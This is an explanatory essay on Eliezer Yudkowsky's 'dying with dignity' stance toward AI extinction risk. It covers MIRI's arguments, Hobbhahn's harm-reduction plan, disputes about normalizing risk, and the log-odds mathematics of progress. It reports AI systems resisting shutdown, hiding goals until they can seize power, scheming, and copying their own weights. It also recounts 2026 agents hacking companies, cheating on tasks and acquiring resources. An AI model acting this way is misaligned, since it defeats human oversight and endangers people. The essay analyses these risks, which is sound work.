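# Dying with Dignity: Maximizing Humanity's Odds of Survival When Failure Looks Near-Certain

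## The pessimists, the plans they reject and the objection they raise

"Dying with dignity" is the name Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, gave in April 2022 to a way of working on a problem one does not expect to solve. The problem is how humanity could survive the arrival of machines far more capable than people. Yudkowsky thinks humanity most likely will not survive, but argued that those who agree should keep improving the odds. The idea is part of a wider dispute among people who take the danger seriously. Some of them write safety plans for a world in which companies keep racing to build such machines, while others reject those plans because they think the danger that remains after every precaution is still larger than anyone should accept.

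*Superintelligence* (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. *Alignment* is the technical problem of reliably directing such a system at the objectives its developers intend. A system that pursues other objectives is misaligned, even if it behaves well while people are watching. Both definitions follow *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. An *AI takeover* happens when one or more AI systems gain so much power over the world that people can no longer overrule them or switch them off. Extinction is a separate event, which the pessimists expect to follow a takeover.

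### Who the pessimists are

Yudkowsky started the institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it aimed to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had realized that someone would have to align such AI with human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, more than a decade before people called it "alignment". His blog posts from 2006 onwards, on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, led to LessWrong, a community blog where much of the present argument takes place. The other leading pessimist is Nate Soares, whom MIRI's *Team* page lists as president; Malo Bourgon is chief executive.

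MIRI describes its history as one of falling hopes. From 2013 to 2018 its researchers worked on foundational mathematics relevant to alignment. In 2017 its leaders grew more worried that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they also tried some engineering-heavy research. By 2020 they doubted that their own work or the field's would produce results in time, and turned to "chasing what scraps of hope remained". After the success of ChatGPT, MIRI shifted towards public persuasion in 2023, and in September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. For the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's username) and Sabien (2026), in a post of the same title, gave away a thousand copies to celebrate "still being alive and fighting".

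These pessimists spent two decades on alignment and concluded that they had failed, which gives their view some weight. But much of their work was mathematics done before today's AI models existed, so its failure is weaker evidence about what large teams might achieve with real systems to study.

### Why they expect failure

MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025, and Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, posted it to LessWrong that August. It argues that AI will not stall at human ability, because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, developers can add computing power by connecting more chips, and AI can speed up AI research itself. It also argues that any system that completes long, complicated tasks in an unpredictable world has to keep steering towards an outcome and find ways round obstacles,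 as a chess program does. Such a system would treat a human who tries to shut it down or change its goal as another obstacle. In MIRI's view, developers cannot choose that goal with any precision. They train a neural network until its behaviour scores well, rather than designing it part by part, so they cannot tell what it will pursue once it is far more capable. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans purely for passing on their genes but produced creatures that crave sweet and fatty flavours and invent junk food. Tests will not settle what a system will pursue either, because it can behave well until it has a real chance to seize power, and a mistake may be fatal the first time it does. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would then, without any malice, take the resources that humans live on and remove humans as possible rivals. MIRI's research leaders put the chance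 of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

That figure is a judgement, and the essay gives no calculation for it. Some of the experts MIRI quotes in support are alarmed but less sure. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested 10% over twenty years as a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 put his own estimate above 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence, said between 10% and 90%. Any of these numbers would justify drastic action. The case for near-certainty depends heavily on the claim that training yields only rough stand-ins for the goals developers want, and that these stand-ins fail as capability grows. The evolution analogy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, and MIRI grants that deep learning is much less random than natural selection.

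Experiments support the pessimists' case a little. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" work of January 2024, which MIRI cites, a model that researchers had trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluation. A model can evidently conceal an aim, though in this case people had put the aim there. The events of 2026 are more worrying. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and by July were hacking other companies, with swarms of them coordinating to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. This fits the claim that capable agents treat restrictions as obstacles. People still dispute whether the same tendency would lead a far stronger system to cause human extinction, and some criticize how the pessimists argue that it would. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on some premises they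 do not fully explain and some examples that do not quite make sense.

MIRI rejects several workarounds that someone who accepts its whole case might still propose. A superintelligence sealed off from the world would be harmless but useless, and companies are building it in order to use it. Attempts to keep it docile by deceiving it would probably fail, since part of intelligence is noticing contradictions. MIRI also thinks it unsound to use unaligned AI systems to align their successors. It expects even a well-funded crash programme to go wrong, because too few people can tell a sound proposal from a lethal one, and many have reasons to oversell the one they favour. MIRI concludes that researchers need more time, perhaps several generations, and the only way it sees to get that time is a *halt*, an enforced international stop to the development of superintelligence.

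### A plan for a race that nobody stops

Someone who writes a *harm-reduction plan* takes the race as given, tries to lower the risk, and admits that much of it will remain. A clear example is *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025 by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn imagines an AI company that fully believes it will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as broadly capable as a person, by 2027. His yardstick for AGI is a system that can replace a top researcher at an AI company without any loss. The imagined company will carry out his plan but will not accept a delay of more than three months, and he wants to have the best possible plan ready for it.

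His median forecast put that system in 2027, between ten thousand and a million automated researchers at AI companies in 2028, and billions of AIs with superhuman general abilities throughout society by 2030. He argued that there should be a plan for this even if readers gave it only a 10% chance. Nearly two years later, the forecast looks realistic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects AI to automate and dramatically accelerate AI research in 2027 and puts the median date for superintelligence, without any slowdown, at perhaps early 2028.

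Hobbhahn assumed that nearly everything else would change little. Governments might make some voluntary commitments binding and require outside audits, but they would sign no major treaty, and neither the United States nor Britain would pass any bigger legislation. Safety researchers would have better versions of their existing tools but no breakthrough, and nobody would be willing to stop racing. He called these assumptions conservative, and someone planning for a bad world has reason to make them, but they do not follow from the forecast. Jurkovic works with dates at least as early and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In many scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, Jurkovic argues, avoiding catastrophe takes aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months, so most nontechnical people in AI safety should be working to bring one about.

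Within his limits, Hobbhahn names two conditions and expects catastrophe by default if they aren't met. The company has to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that neither a thief nor the model itself can copy them out. And the first AI that greatly speeds up research, perhaps tenfold, must not be successfully *scheming*, which means pursuing its own aims while hiding them from its overseers. If both conditions hold, the company keeps that system away from the public and uses it for safety research. Hobbhahn suggests it might do a hundred years of human work in less than one. The company then uses the results to make the next system trustworthy, and repeats the process with each later system. The plan therefore hands most of the alignment problem to an AI that people have good grounds to trust but have not fully aligned, which is very close to what MIRI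 calls unsound.

Of the practical measures, he considers it indispensable to keep the AI's reasoning in a form that people can read, monitor that reasoning, prepare safeguards that would hold even against a scheming model, test for scheming and learn how it arises, and tighten security. He thinks better alignment training, longer-term research, openness about safety plans and a company culture that puts safety first are important but less urgent.

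Hobbhahn does not think his suggestions are "anywhere near sufficient". He says the approach has almost no theoretical grounding and compares it to asking whether one could at least add brakes to a car, before anyone has considered seatbelts or airbags. A better plan, he writes, would state how much risk to expect and how much the developer is willing to take. His own plan may be inconsistent, since a company that refuses to pause for longer than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. He thinks it is likely impossible to reach the safety culture he wants in the time available, or to meet every requirement of the highest security level. When one reader objected that leaving out a single safeguard would not make catastrophe very likely, Hobbhahn agreed and restated his claim to say that the chance of disaster would be well below 100%, but clearly higher than he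 was willing to accept or than humanity should accept.

### The objection

Another reader, Akash, remarked that the plan assumes governments will not react in time and so leaves out work that might get them to react, such as demonstrations of dangerous capabilities, briefings for senior officials and preparation for emergencies. Akash thought the assumption reasonable and did not mean the remark as a criticism.

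The pessimists raise a harsher objection, the *normalization objection*, which is that publishing or following such a plan makes an unacceptable risk of catastrophe look acceptable. They argue that the danger ought to stop the work, but the plan lists precautions to take while the work goes on, and companies can point to that list when someone asks them to stop. MIRI comes close to this charge when it writes that the industry's alignment efforts often seem to serve as "a fig leaf to ward off regulation".

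The dispute continued in the autumn of 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he also wants a fallback. In his Plan C, safety-minded companies keep a lead over their rivals and use it to do alignment research just before superintelligence. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) attacks the view that the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", with no plan in case the race continues anyway. Two days later, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Zvi, 2026), where he plainly stated the intuition behind the normalization objection: "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." But he also thought the two camps differ less in practice than they first appear to.

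If that is right, it is awkward for the pessimists, who have turned down plans like Hobbhahn's but still have to decide what to do with the time that remains. Forecasting near-certain failure doesn't make that choice obvious. Their alternative may not differ in practice from harm reduction, since both camps are trying to improve odds they consider bad. The normalization objection may also apply to them, because telling the public that extinction is almost certain, and then describing a dignified way of carrying on, may help people get used to the idea.

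## What dying with dignity means

Yudkowsky set out the idea in a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022. He said it was obvious that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, and he treated survival as out of reach. He suggested that anyone who agreed should instead aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity than it would without them.

### A goal for people who expect to lose

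Yudkowsky was partly addressing a problem of motivation. Someone who wants humanity to survive but thinks the chance is tiny gets little encouragement from doubling it, since that only takes it, in his words, "from 0% to 0%". He therefore measured dignity in humanity's log-odds of survival, a scale on which doubling even a very small chance counts as a full unit of progress.

His main example was the work of Chris Olah, a leading researcher in *interpretability*, the attempt to work out what a neural network is doing from its internal numbers. Yudkowsky expected that, at the pace of 2022, this work would at best let somebody at Google's DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know, because seeing that a system may be plotting does not tell anyone how to build one that isn't. So the managers would carry on,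 reasoning that the warning was uncertain, that rivals were close behind, and that stopping would not help anyway if the pessimists were right. Before long the troublesome signal would disappear.

Yudkowsky still preferred this to a world without Olah. He thought humanity would die with more dignity if managers had heard a clear warning and found plausible-sounding reasons to ignore it. It would be less dignified if researchers had tried to build a warning tool but run out of time to adapt it to the newest model, and least dignified if nobody had tried.

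Yudkowsky judged MIRI's failure the same way. He was sad that the institute had not solved alignment but did not regret that it had tried, because otherwise people might have faced the end wondering whether one serious effort would have been enough. The attempt also left a few people who understood why training an AI to look friendly does not make it friendly in situations far from its training. He did not expect anyone to listen to them. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic listened and held back, he thought Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

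In these examples, Yudkowsky sometimes uses "dignity" in roughly the everyday sense, for how humanity's end would look on its tombstone, and sometimes only for the log-odds of survival. The same actions usually improve both, but a warning that managers are certain to ignore reflects well on whoever gave it without changing the chance of survival. A warning earns dignity in the second sense only if the managers might listen, or if the skill behind it might be useful for something else.

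Yudkowsky said the real subtext of the post was that, with enough dignity, humanity might still survive. He might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that makes the problem easier than he thinks. He called this a *positive model violation*, or more loosely a miracle, though he meant a good surprise rather than an event with a negligible chance of happening. If one came along, people who had already been doing serious work and facing the facts would be much better placed to use it.

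He accepted this in principle but immediately told readers not to count on it. When engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually blows up sooner than they feared rather than flying where they wanted on half the fuel. He also did not think that frightened people suddenly start making careful decisions. Instead, he offered a reward that a person could actually get. Anyone who helps humanity die with one more point of dignity, he wrote, personally dies with a hundred.

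### Where the phrase came from

Yudkowsky had been using the phrase for more than six months by then. In early September 2021 he held an online chat about AGI with a group of anonymous invited participants, and MIRI (2021) published an edited transcript on 11 November. One participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he could dictate it. He first replied, "I don't know." He saw no way out through hard work alone, so they could only hope for a miracle and prepare for it without knowing what it would be. He said that such preparation probably looks like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline". The *mainline* is the course of events a person expects, as opposed to one they hope for.

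Another participant asked what this would look like in practice. Yudkowsky offered a few ideas but had little faith in them. National security officials might convince their foreign counterparts that stealing AGI code and running it is as bad as launching a full nuclear attack. More AI companies might stop publishing their results, or agree not to race one another at the end. But he did not know how to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, and none of this would save anyone without technical progress on alignment, where he was not sure what to try himself. At that time he thought the main obstacle was technical, and that even a handful of major governments could not stop somebody else from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. MIRI now takes a very different position and asks for an enforced halt.

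He was more definite about wanting someone to build the capacity to run large machine-learning projects in secret, staffed by people he or others had vetted as trustworthy. He had some ideas of his own to test this way, which he called stupid, but his better reason was that almost any lucky technical discovery would need such a project. If researchers found a way to align an AGI, they would still need time to make it work, and they would lose that time if every intermediate result leaked to competitors. This is probably the clearest example of what he means by being in a position to use a miracle, since a team can build that capacity without knowing what the miracle will be.

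Yudkowsky used the word again later that September, in an exchange of comments with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. He imagined an AI that openly plots against its operators and then stops. Dignified operators would conclude that it had learned to hide its plans. The operators he expected would celebrate, thinking their latest fix had worked. Operators with even less dignity would have tried no fix and would assume that the AI had become clever enough to be nice. He called the general tendency the "Law of Undignified Failure".

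In this usage, an undignified death is one that people bring on themselves through an avoidable mistake. This helps connect the two meanings in the later post, because avoiding such mistakes makes humanity look better and also improves its odds, at least if some of the remaining problems turn out to be solvable.

### What it asks of a person

Most of the April 2022 post is Yudkowsky answering questions from an imaginary reader, who first asks whether "dying with dignity" means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky calls this ridiculous, since giving up would not raise anyone's odds of survival. He also considers it beneath his dignity to pretend that he does not regret the death of his planet.

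He does not ask people to work themselves to exhaustion either. He had fought hardest when the chance of survival looked closer to 50%, because effort changes the outcome most in that range, and he had partly burned himself out. He called that a deliberate choice, made knowing it would not go on forever. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. He still said that people who fight slightly longer die with slightly more dignity. But the standard sets no minimum, and someone who has already done a lot can, as he said of himself, be a little kind to themselves.

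Yudkowsky also advises against public panic. When the imaginary reader asks about running through the streets wailing of doom, he recommends having a breakdown privately in the bedroom, or with a trusted friend. He argues that if people who believe in the danger behave as though they cannot control themselves, others will associate the belief with that behaviour and be less likely to cooperate if an unexpected hope appears. He also rejects comforting lies and the habit of assuming that a favourite scheme must work because everyone is dead otherwise. He thinks both make people lose touch with the real world, where any real chance would appear.

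Frank talk about doom can also frighten people, and Yudkowsky's reader asks whether it might drive fools to desperate acts. Yudkowsky admits that it might. He says he had followed a rule of not panicking people for a while, without much success, and that no plans were left for panic to disrupt. He thought that in the worlds where humanity survives, it does so partly because people talked about the danger. This is a guess, and his claim about plans was too strong even then, since other researchers had plans that he thought would fail.

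### How much of it was a joke

The post is dated April 1, and in its last exchange the reader asks hopefully whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" He then revises his answer and calls the post a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters ever became that desperate. He meant the exchange as an easy way out for people who would react badly to the rest, but it left others unsure how much he believed.

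Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, cleared this up in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares read and endorsed. He said the only jokes were the answer just described, including the line about a preview, and the headline announcing "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. Bensinger found the headline comical because neither a belief that doom is likely nor a way of framing one's work to oneself is a strategy. He said the rest was Yudkowsky's honest opinion, with no more exaggeration than his posts usually contain.

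The "0%" was not literal. Bensinger took it to mean a chance too small to estimate well, and small enough that a lot of progress would still leave it below 10%. He would have been shocked if Yudkowsky's real figure were as low as one in a billion. Yudkowsky gave no figure in the post, so readers have no starting point for working out how much one more unit of dignity is worth.

Bensinger guessed that the post appeared when it did because Yudkowsky and Soares had grown even gloomier over the years and less sure which actions would help. He thought they had also come to believe that survival was likelier if people in the field talked more candidly. Soares was already pessimistic in 2014, when a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose above 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where some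 important people in AI had impressed him, and then fell again.

### How common the pessimism was at MIRI

Bensinger also addressed several possible readings of the headline. He confirmed that a plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their influence on decisions, thought success very unlikely and would run the institute accordingly. He denied that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, that it would refuse to become more hopeful if things improved, or that it required its staff to think in terms of dignity. Citing figures, he also denied that everyone on the research team put the chance of success below 5%.

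They came from a survey Bensinger had run in May 2021. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports that he sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI and that 44 replied, including five of the 17 recipients at MIRI. On the second of the survey's two questions, those five answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The median across all respondents was 30%.

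The question behind these figures covered more than extinction. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. As one respondent pointed out, this might include a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still. Another respondent counted the possibility that an AI reshapes human preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfies them. If the respondents at MIRI read the question this way, some of them may have thought extinction a good deal less likely than their answers suggest.

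Three of the five left at least a 30% chance that AI would not ruin the future in this way. The sample is very small, but these three answers are enough to show that not everyone at the institute thought failure near-certain. People who thought it far from certain worked alongside people who thought survival almost hopeless. Bensinger warned that the twelve who did not reply might have been gloomier or more hopeful than those who did. The survey was also nearly a year old when he cited it, though he did not think views had changed much.

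The spread also affects who the stance applies to. A researcher who sees a 30% chance of a good outcome doesn't need a special unit to notice progress, because raising that chance to 40% is plainly worth doing. The change of goal is for someone who thinks the chance is close to zero and could do excellent work without visibly changing it.

### The complaint about morale

In one of the best-known replies to the post, a commenter called AI_WAIFU did not dispute the odds but objected that, on an emotional level, a goal of helping humanity die with dignity is "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future, and did not want to look back from a world that had survived and find that dignity had been the aim. AI_WAIFU also thought the attitude was likely to push people into "ineffective doomerism", and proposed instead to think carefully,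 make a plan, put on some rousing music and get to work.

Bensinger said he loved both the comment and the post, and thought each was guarding against a different danger. People who refuse to think about losing can lose sight of reality, and people who try to die with more dignity can lose the will to work. Which danger is greater depends on the person, so he suggested that people try different framings and keep whichever works for them. He did not recommend Yudkowsky's framing to everyone, because he expected people's minds to work very differently from one another.

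The other comments support his view, though they are only a few anecdotes. One reader wrote that the post had helped convince them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume the experts would. Another said they were going drinking. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction was more common, and people who quietly lost heart are less likely to have commented.

Yudkowsky's own standard supports the complaint, perhaps more than he intended. If dignity is whatever raises the odds of survival, then someone who works less because of the word gains dignity by dropping it. One commenter suggested replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post, thinking this would motivate people better and be no less accurate. When another reader found the word upsetting in something Soares had written, someone proposed a browser tool that would replace it with something sillier. Neither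 replacement would change what Yudkowsky recommended.

But Bensinger's answer works better for private thoughts, where people can choose their own framing, than for public writing. A writer with thousands of readers can't control how each of them takes the framing, and some will read it before they know whether it suits them.

### Advice about feelings, and claims about the world

Readers seem to have taken the post largely as emotional advice. According to *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a collection of resources last updated in April 2023, many people in the community responded by posting their own emotional strategies for facing doom. Yudkowsky had invited this by saying he was reframing the problem "especially on an emotional level".

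*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a reader's summary, explains the advice as a remedy for inaction. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance. Changing their psychology would be ideal but is very hard. Otherwise, they could persuade themselves that something will probably work, or change their goal from survival to improving the odds of it. False hope does more damage than changing the goal, because one mistaken belief leads to others and then to bad decisions. But changing the goal is also risky. The summary compares it to trying to try, and someone who is rewarded for effort may settle for the appearance of it.

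*Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025) explains how Yudkowsky stays sane while expecting the end of the world. He finds the character who goes mad as doom approaches a boring cliché, he avoids making the end of the world a story about himself, and he just decides to stay sane. He expected almost nobody to be able to copy this and told readers to find their own methods. One reader objected that sanity also requires knowing what to do, and a reply suggested "Stay still, die quietly" as a minimal plan until a better one came to mind. That plan may be enough to keep a person sane, but it would earn no dignity in Yudkowsky's 2022 sense, because it does nothing for humanity's odds of survival.

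The post's strategy consists of factual claims, which could be false regardless of how anyone feels about them. Yudkowsky claims that no present plan is likely to work, that if humanity survives it will be because of a surprise nobody can now identify, and that honest, competent work on the problem as it appears is the best preparation for such a surprise. The third claim is the weakest, since some surprises might help only people who had bet on them in advance. It also depends least on despair. A researcher who gave humanity a 30% or even a 70% chance would still have good reason to want trustworthy teams, secure projects and operators who notice when an AI has learned to hide its plans.

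## Log-odds as a measure of progress

Yudkowsky's unit of dignity is simple to calculate, but a person who tries to collect as many units as possible can end up choosing actions that make survival less likely.

### Odds and bits

Let p be the probability that humanity survives. The *odds* of survival are p/(1 − p), the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance gives odds of 1 to 1, a 10% chance gives 1 to 9, and a 0.1% chance gives 1 to 999. The *log-odds* are the logarithm of the odds, measured in *bits* when the logarithm is base 2. Gaining one bit doubles the odds. Log-odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it, and they have no limit in either direction.

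One extra bit takes a chance of p to 2p/(1 + p). How much that changes the chance of survival depends heavily on the starting point:

| Chance before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 80% | 88.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

One bit roughly doubles the chance of survival only when that chance is small. Doubling a 0.1% chance takes 1.001 bits, doubling a 10% chance takes 1.17, and doubling a 25% chance takes 1.58. No finite number of bits can double a 50% chance, because that would mean certainty. Yudkowsky's statement that a project which doubles humanity's chance of survival earns one bit is therefore an approximation, but it is very accurate for chances as low as he believes ours to be.

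For small improvements there is a simple formula. If L is the log-odds in natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 of these units), then a small change dL changes the probability by

dp = p(1 − p) dL.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is about 0.001 at 0.1%. The same small step in log-odds therefore raises the chance of survival about 250 times as much at 50% as at 0.1%. This is why Yudkowsky worked hardest when he thought the chance was closer to 50%.

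### The logistic success curve

Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), the *logistic curve*, a stretched S that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Yudkowsky used it to discuss hard projects more than four years before the "dignity" post, in two fictional dialogues about computer security that built on an earlier talk about AI alignment. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a philanthropist called Amber asks Coral, a security professional, why secure software needs to be a subject of its own. Amber returns two days later, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, with a problem about a company she has invested in. The company has raised a hundred million dollars to build drones that buy and sell things in countries with poor markets, and its head, Mr. Topaz, plans to think about security once a prototype works.

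Coral considers the project hopeless. She says that security can't be added afterwards, that someone with a rare talent for it would have to be at least a cofounder, and that a careful version would take two years longer or 50% longer, whichever is less. Mr. Topaz doesn't know he lacks the talent, and he worries that a competitor might finish first. Amber pleads that raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would still be worth a great deal to the people who need the drones.

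Coral answers that progress on such a project multiplies the odds of success, so nobody can expect to add ten percentage points by working harder. She puts the odds at a million to one against. She guesses that being very tactful with Mr. Topaz might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to one against, but the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. If a project's fundamentals implied a 15% chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise it to 30% or 80%.

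Bits make the comparison easier. A fivefold improvement in the odds is about 2.3 bits. The same 2.3 bits would raise Coral's project from 15% to 47%, while Amber's ten percentage points would require nearly 17 bits.

In 2017 Yudkowsky used the curve to argue for giving up on some projects. Coral tells Amber that people sometimes have to triage and abandon what they cannot save. She suggests that someone else might start a safer drone company, though she doubts Amber could pick the right person to run it. In 2022 Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same curve. The two lessons are consistent, because an investor can look for another company but humanity has no other planet where the odds are 15%. Coral's advice still applies within the field, where people can leave a hopeless line of research for a better one. MIRI's move from mathematics to public persuasion looks like such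 triage.

Coral says only that success "often" follows a logistic curve, and her numbers are made up. One reader of the 2022 post sketched a reason to expect the curve. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold t, and the quality researchers achieve follows a logistic distribution with mean x and spread s. The log-odds of success, in natural logarithms, are then (x − t)/s. Each unit increase in x adds 1/s to the log-odds, however high the threshold is.

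The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If the variation followed an ordinary bell curve, which has thinner tails, each unit of research would add more bits the further researchers were below the threshold. If the tails were very fat, it would add fewer bits the further below they were. Nobody has data to show which shape is right for a problem humanity faces only once, so the claim that research adds bits at a steady rate is a modelling assumption.

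### A unit for people who disagree

If the assumption is roughly right, people with very different forecasts can use the same measure of progress. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, made this case in the comments. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its wording, but he liked the idea of valuing actions by log-odds.

Christiano gave an example in which he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then find a practical way to make sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model, which suggests that other theoretical problems are easier than they looked. Christiano might cut his estimate to 10%, and Yudkowsky might cut his to 98%. Christiano would say the discovery had halved the risk, while Yudkowsky would say it had removed about a hundredth of it. But if they measure progress in log-odds of survival,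 they almost agree about how much the discovery helped. Christiano's chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%, a gain of 1.17 bits, and Yudkowsky's rises from 1% to 2%, a gain of 1.01 bits. Christiano thought their real disagreement was about how doomed humanity was anyway.

Another commenter compared the problem to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning that the first digit is 3 is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Two people can agree on that even if they disagree about how many dials remain. Someone who thinks the lock has three dials expects to need 6.6 more bits, and someone who thinks it has ten expects to need almost 30 more.

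Another commenter offered a version without logarithms. Survivors of a plane crash at sea know that the shore lies to the west but not how far away it is. An optimist and a pessimist among them can agree on how far they have swum and which way to keep swimming.

Log-odds work as a shared measure of progress only if people agree on whether an action raises or lowers the odds of survival. In AI safety they often don't, and switching to log-odds doesn't settle the dispute. Hobbhahn might credit his plan of handing alignment work to AI with several bits, while MIRI might give it zero or a negative number.

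A reader also told Christiano that they had never seen anyone argue about the chance of success using numbers rigorous enough to make the mathematics useful. That seems right, since nobody knows how to count the bits in an interpretability paper, and Christiano's figures were an illustration. Bits still help people avoid one confusion, where two researchers seem to disagree about a piece of work but really disagree about everything else.

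### Is it the goal or only the unit?

A good unit of measurement isn't necessarily a good goal. The commenter Vaniver pointed out that he measures his wealth in dollars, but that doesn't make every extra dollar equally valuable to him. On this reading, Yudkowsky proposed a unit for measuring progress without specifying how much anyone should value more of it.

Yudkowsky offered dignity as something to aim for, and some readers took log-odds to be the aim. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to his post, attributes to him the claim that we should maximize the log-odds of humanity's survival. It accepts that claim for the sake of argument and objects only that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to pursue that goal.

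Maximizing log-odds and maximizing probability lead to the same choice when each action has one known chance of survival, because log-odds rise whenever probability rises.

The two goals can favor different actions when people are unsure of humanity's chance of survival. Someone might think the chance is 1% if alignment is hard and 0.1% if it is very hard, without knowing which is true. Averaging the two probabilities and then converting the result to log-odds always ranks actions by the overall chance of survival, but converting each probability to log-odds before averaging can give a different ranking.

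### The incoherence objection

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher who comments as jessicata, raised this problem under the post. She called maximizing log-odds interesting but incoherent, because it breaks the conditions for consistent choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s. They proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet these conditions acts as though maximizing the average of some measure of value, called *utility*.

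If survival and extinction are the only possible outcomes, with utilities S and E, a gamble with probability p of survival has expected utility E + p(S − E). This is linear in p, so a consistent person who prefers survival must always choose the gamble with the higher overall chance of it. Log-odds are not linear in probability, so choosing the gamble with the highest average log-odds can favor a different one.

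Taylor's example compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with a 50/50 lottery between a 0.1% and a 1% chance. The lottery is better because it gives humanity an overall chance of 0.55%. In log-odds, however, 0.1% is −9.96 bits and 1% is −6.63 bits, so the lottery averages −8.30 bits, equivalent to a sure chance of about 0.32%. The sure 0.5% is −7.64 bits. Someone who maximizes average log-odds would therefore turn down the lottery and lower humanity's overall chance of survival.

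The dignity score also depends on when people learn the result. Before they know which chance applies, the lottery counts as a single 0.55% chance, at −7.50 bits. Afterward, the score is either −9.96 or −6.63 bits, which is 0.80 bits lower on average, even though humanity's prospects are the same. Taylor noted that this could lead people to avoid learning facts that bear on survival. They might even accept a cut in humanity's chance from 0.55% to 0.33% to avoid finding out.

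This would be an absurd result for Yudkowsky, who asks people above all to face the facts. A researcher might test whether an approach to alignment is nearly useless or merely unpromising. The test could be very valuable, because bad news would free the researcher to try something else. But a strict maximizer of average log-odds would count learning the result as a loss in itself, and would run the test only if the expected benefit exceeded that loss.

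Above 50% the curve bends the other way. An even lottery between 99% and 99.9% gives an overall chance of 99.45%, but its average log-odds equal those of a sure 99.68%. The same person would now choose the lottery over a sure 99.5%, accepting a slightly higher risk of extinction for an even chance of reaching 99.9%. Taylor's example uses the logarithm of the probability, which is almost the same as log-odds when the chance is tiny. But that logarithm bends the same way at every probability, so it doesn't produce this reversal.

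Preferences that shift with the timing of news can also cost a person money. Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* describes someone who pays to exchange one lottery ticket for another before a coin flip and, if the coin lands heads, pays to change back. A similar trick works on someone who maximizes average log-odds. If they hold Taylor's lottery and learn that they will hear the result, they will pay to switch to the sure 0.5%. If they then learn that nobody will announce the result after all, the lottery will look like a 0.55% chance, and they will pay again to get back the lottery they started with.

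Taylor also asked whether the goal should treat different kinds of uncertainty differently. The difficulty of alignment may already be fixed but unknown, whereas the outcome of a chance event in physics may not be settled yet. Averaging log-odds, unlike maximizing the chance of survival, requires deciding which unknowns to include in p and which to average over afterwards, and the score depends on that decision.

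### Betting fractions of a bankroll

Yudkowsky replied that pursuing log-odds in the short term can be the right way to maximize probability in the long term. He compared this to a gambler betting only a fraction of their money each time.

The idea is based on a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly make a bet that doubles their stake 51% of the time and loses it otherwise. If they stake everything each time, their average wealth grows by 2% a bet. But that average comes from a few long winning streaks, and after ten bets there is a 99.9% chance that they are broke.

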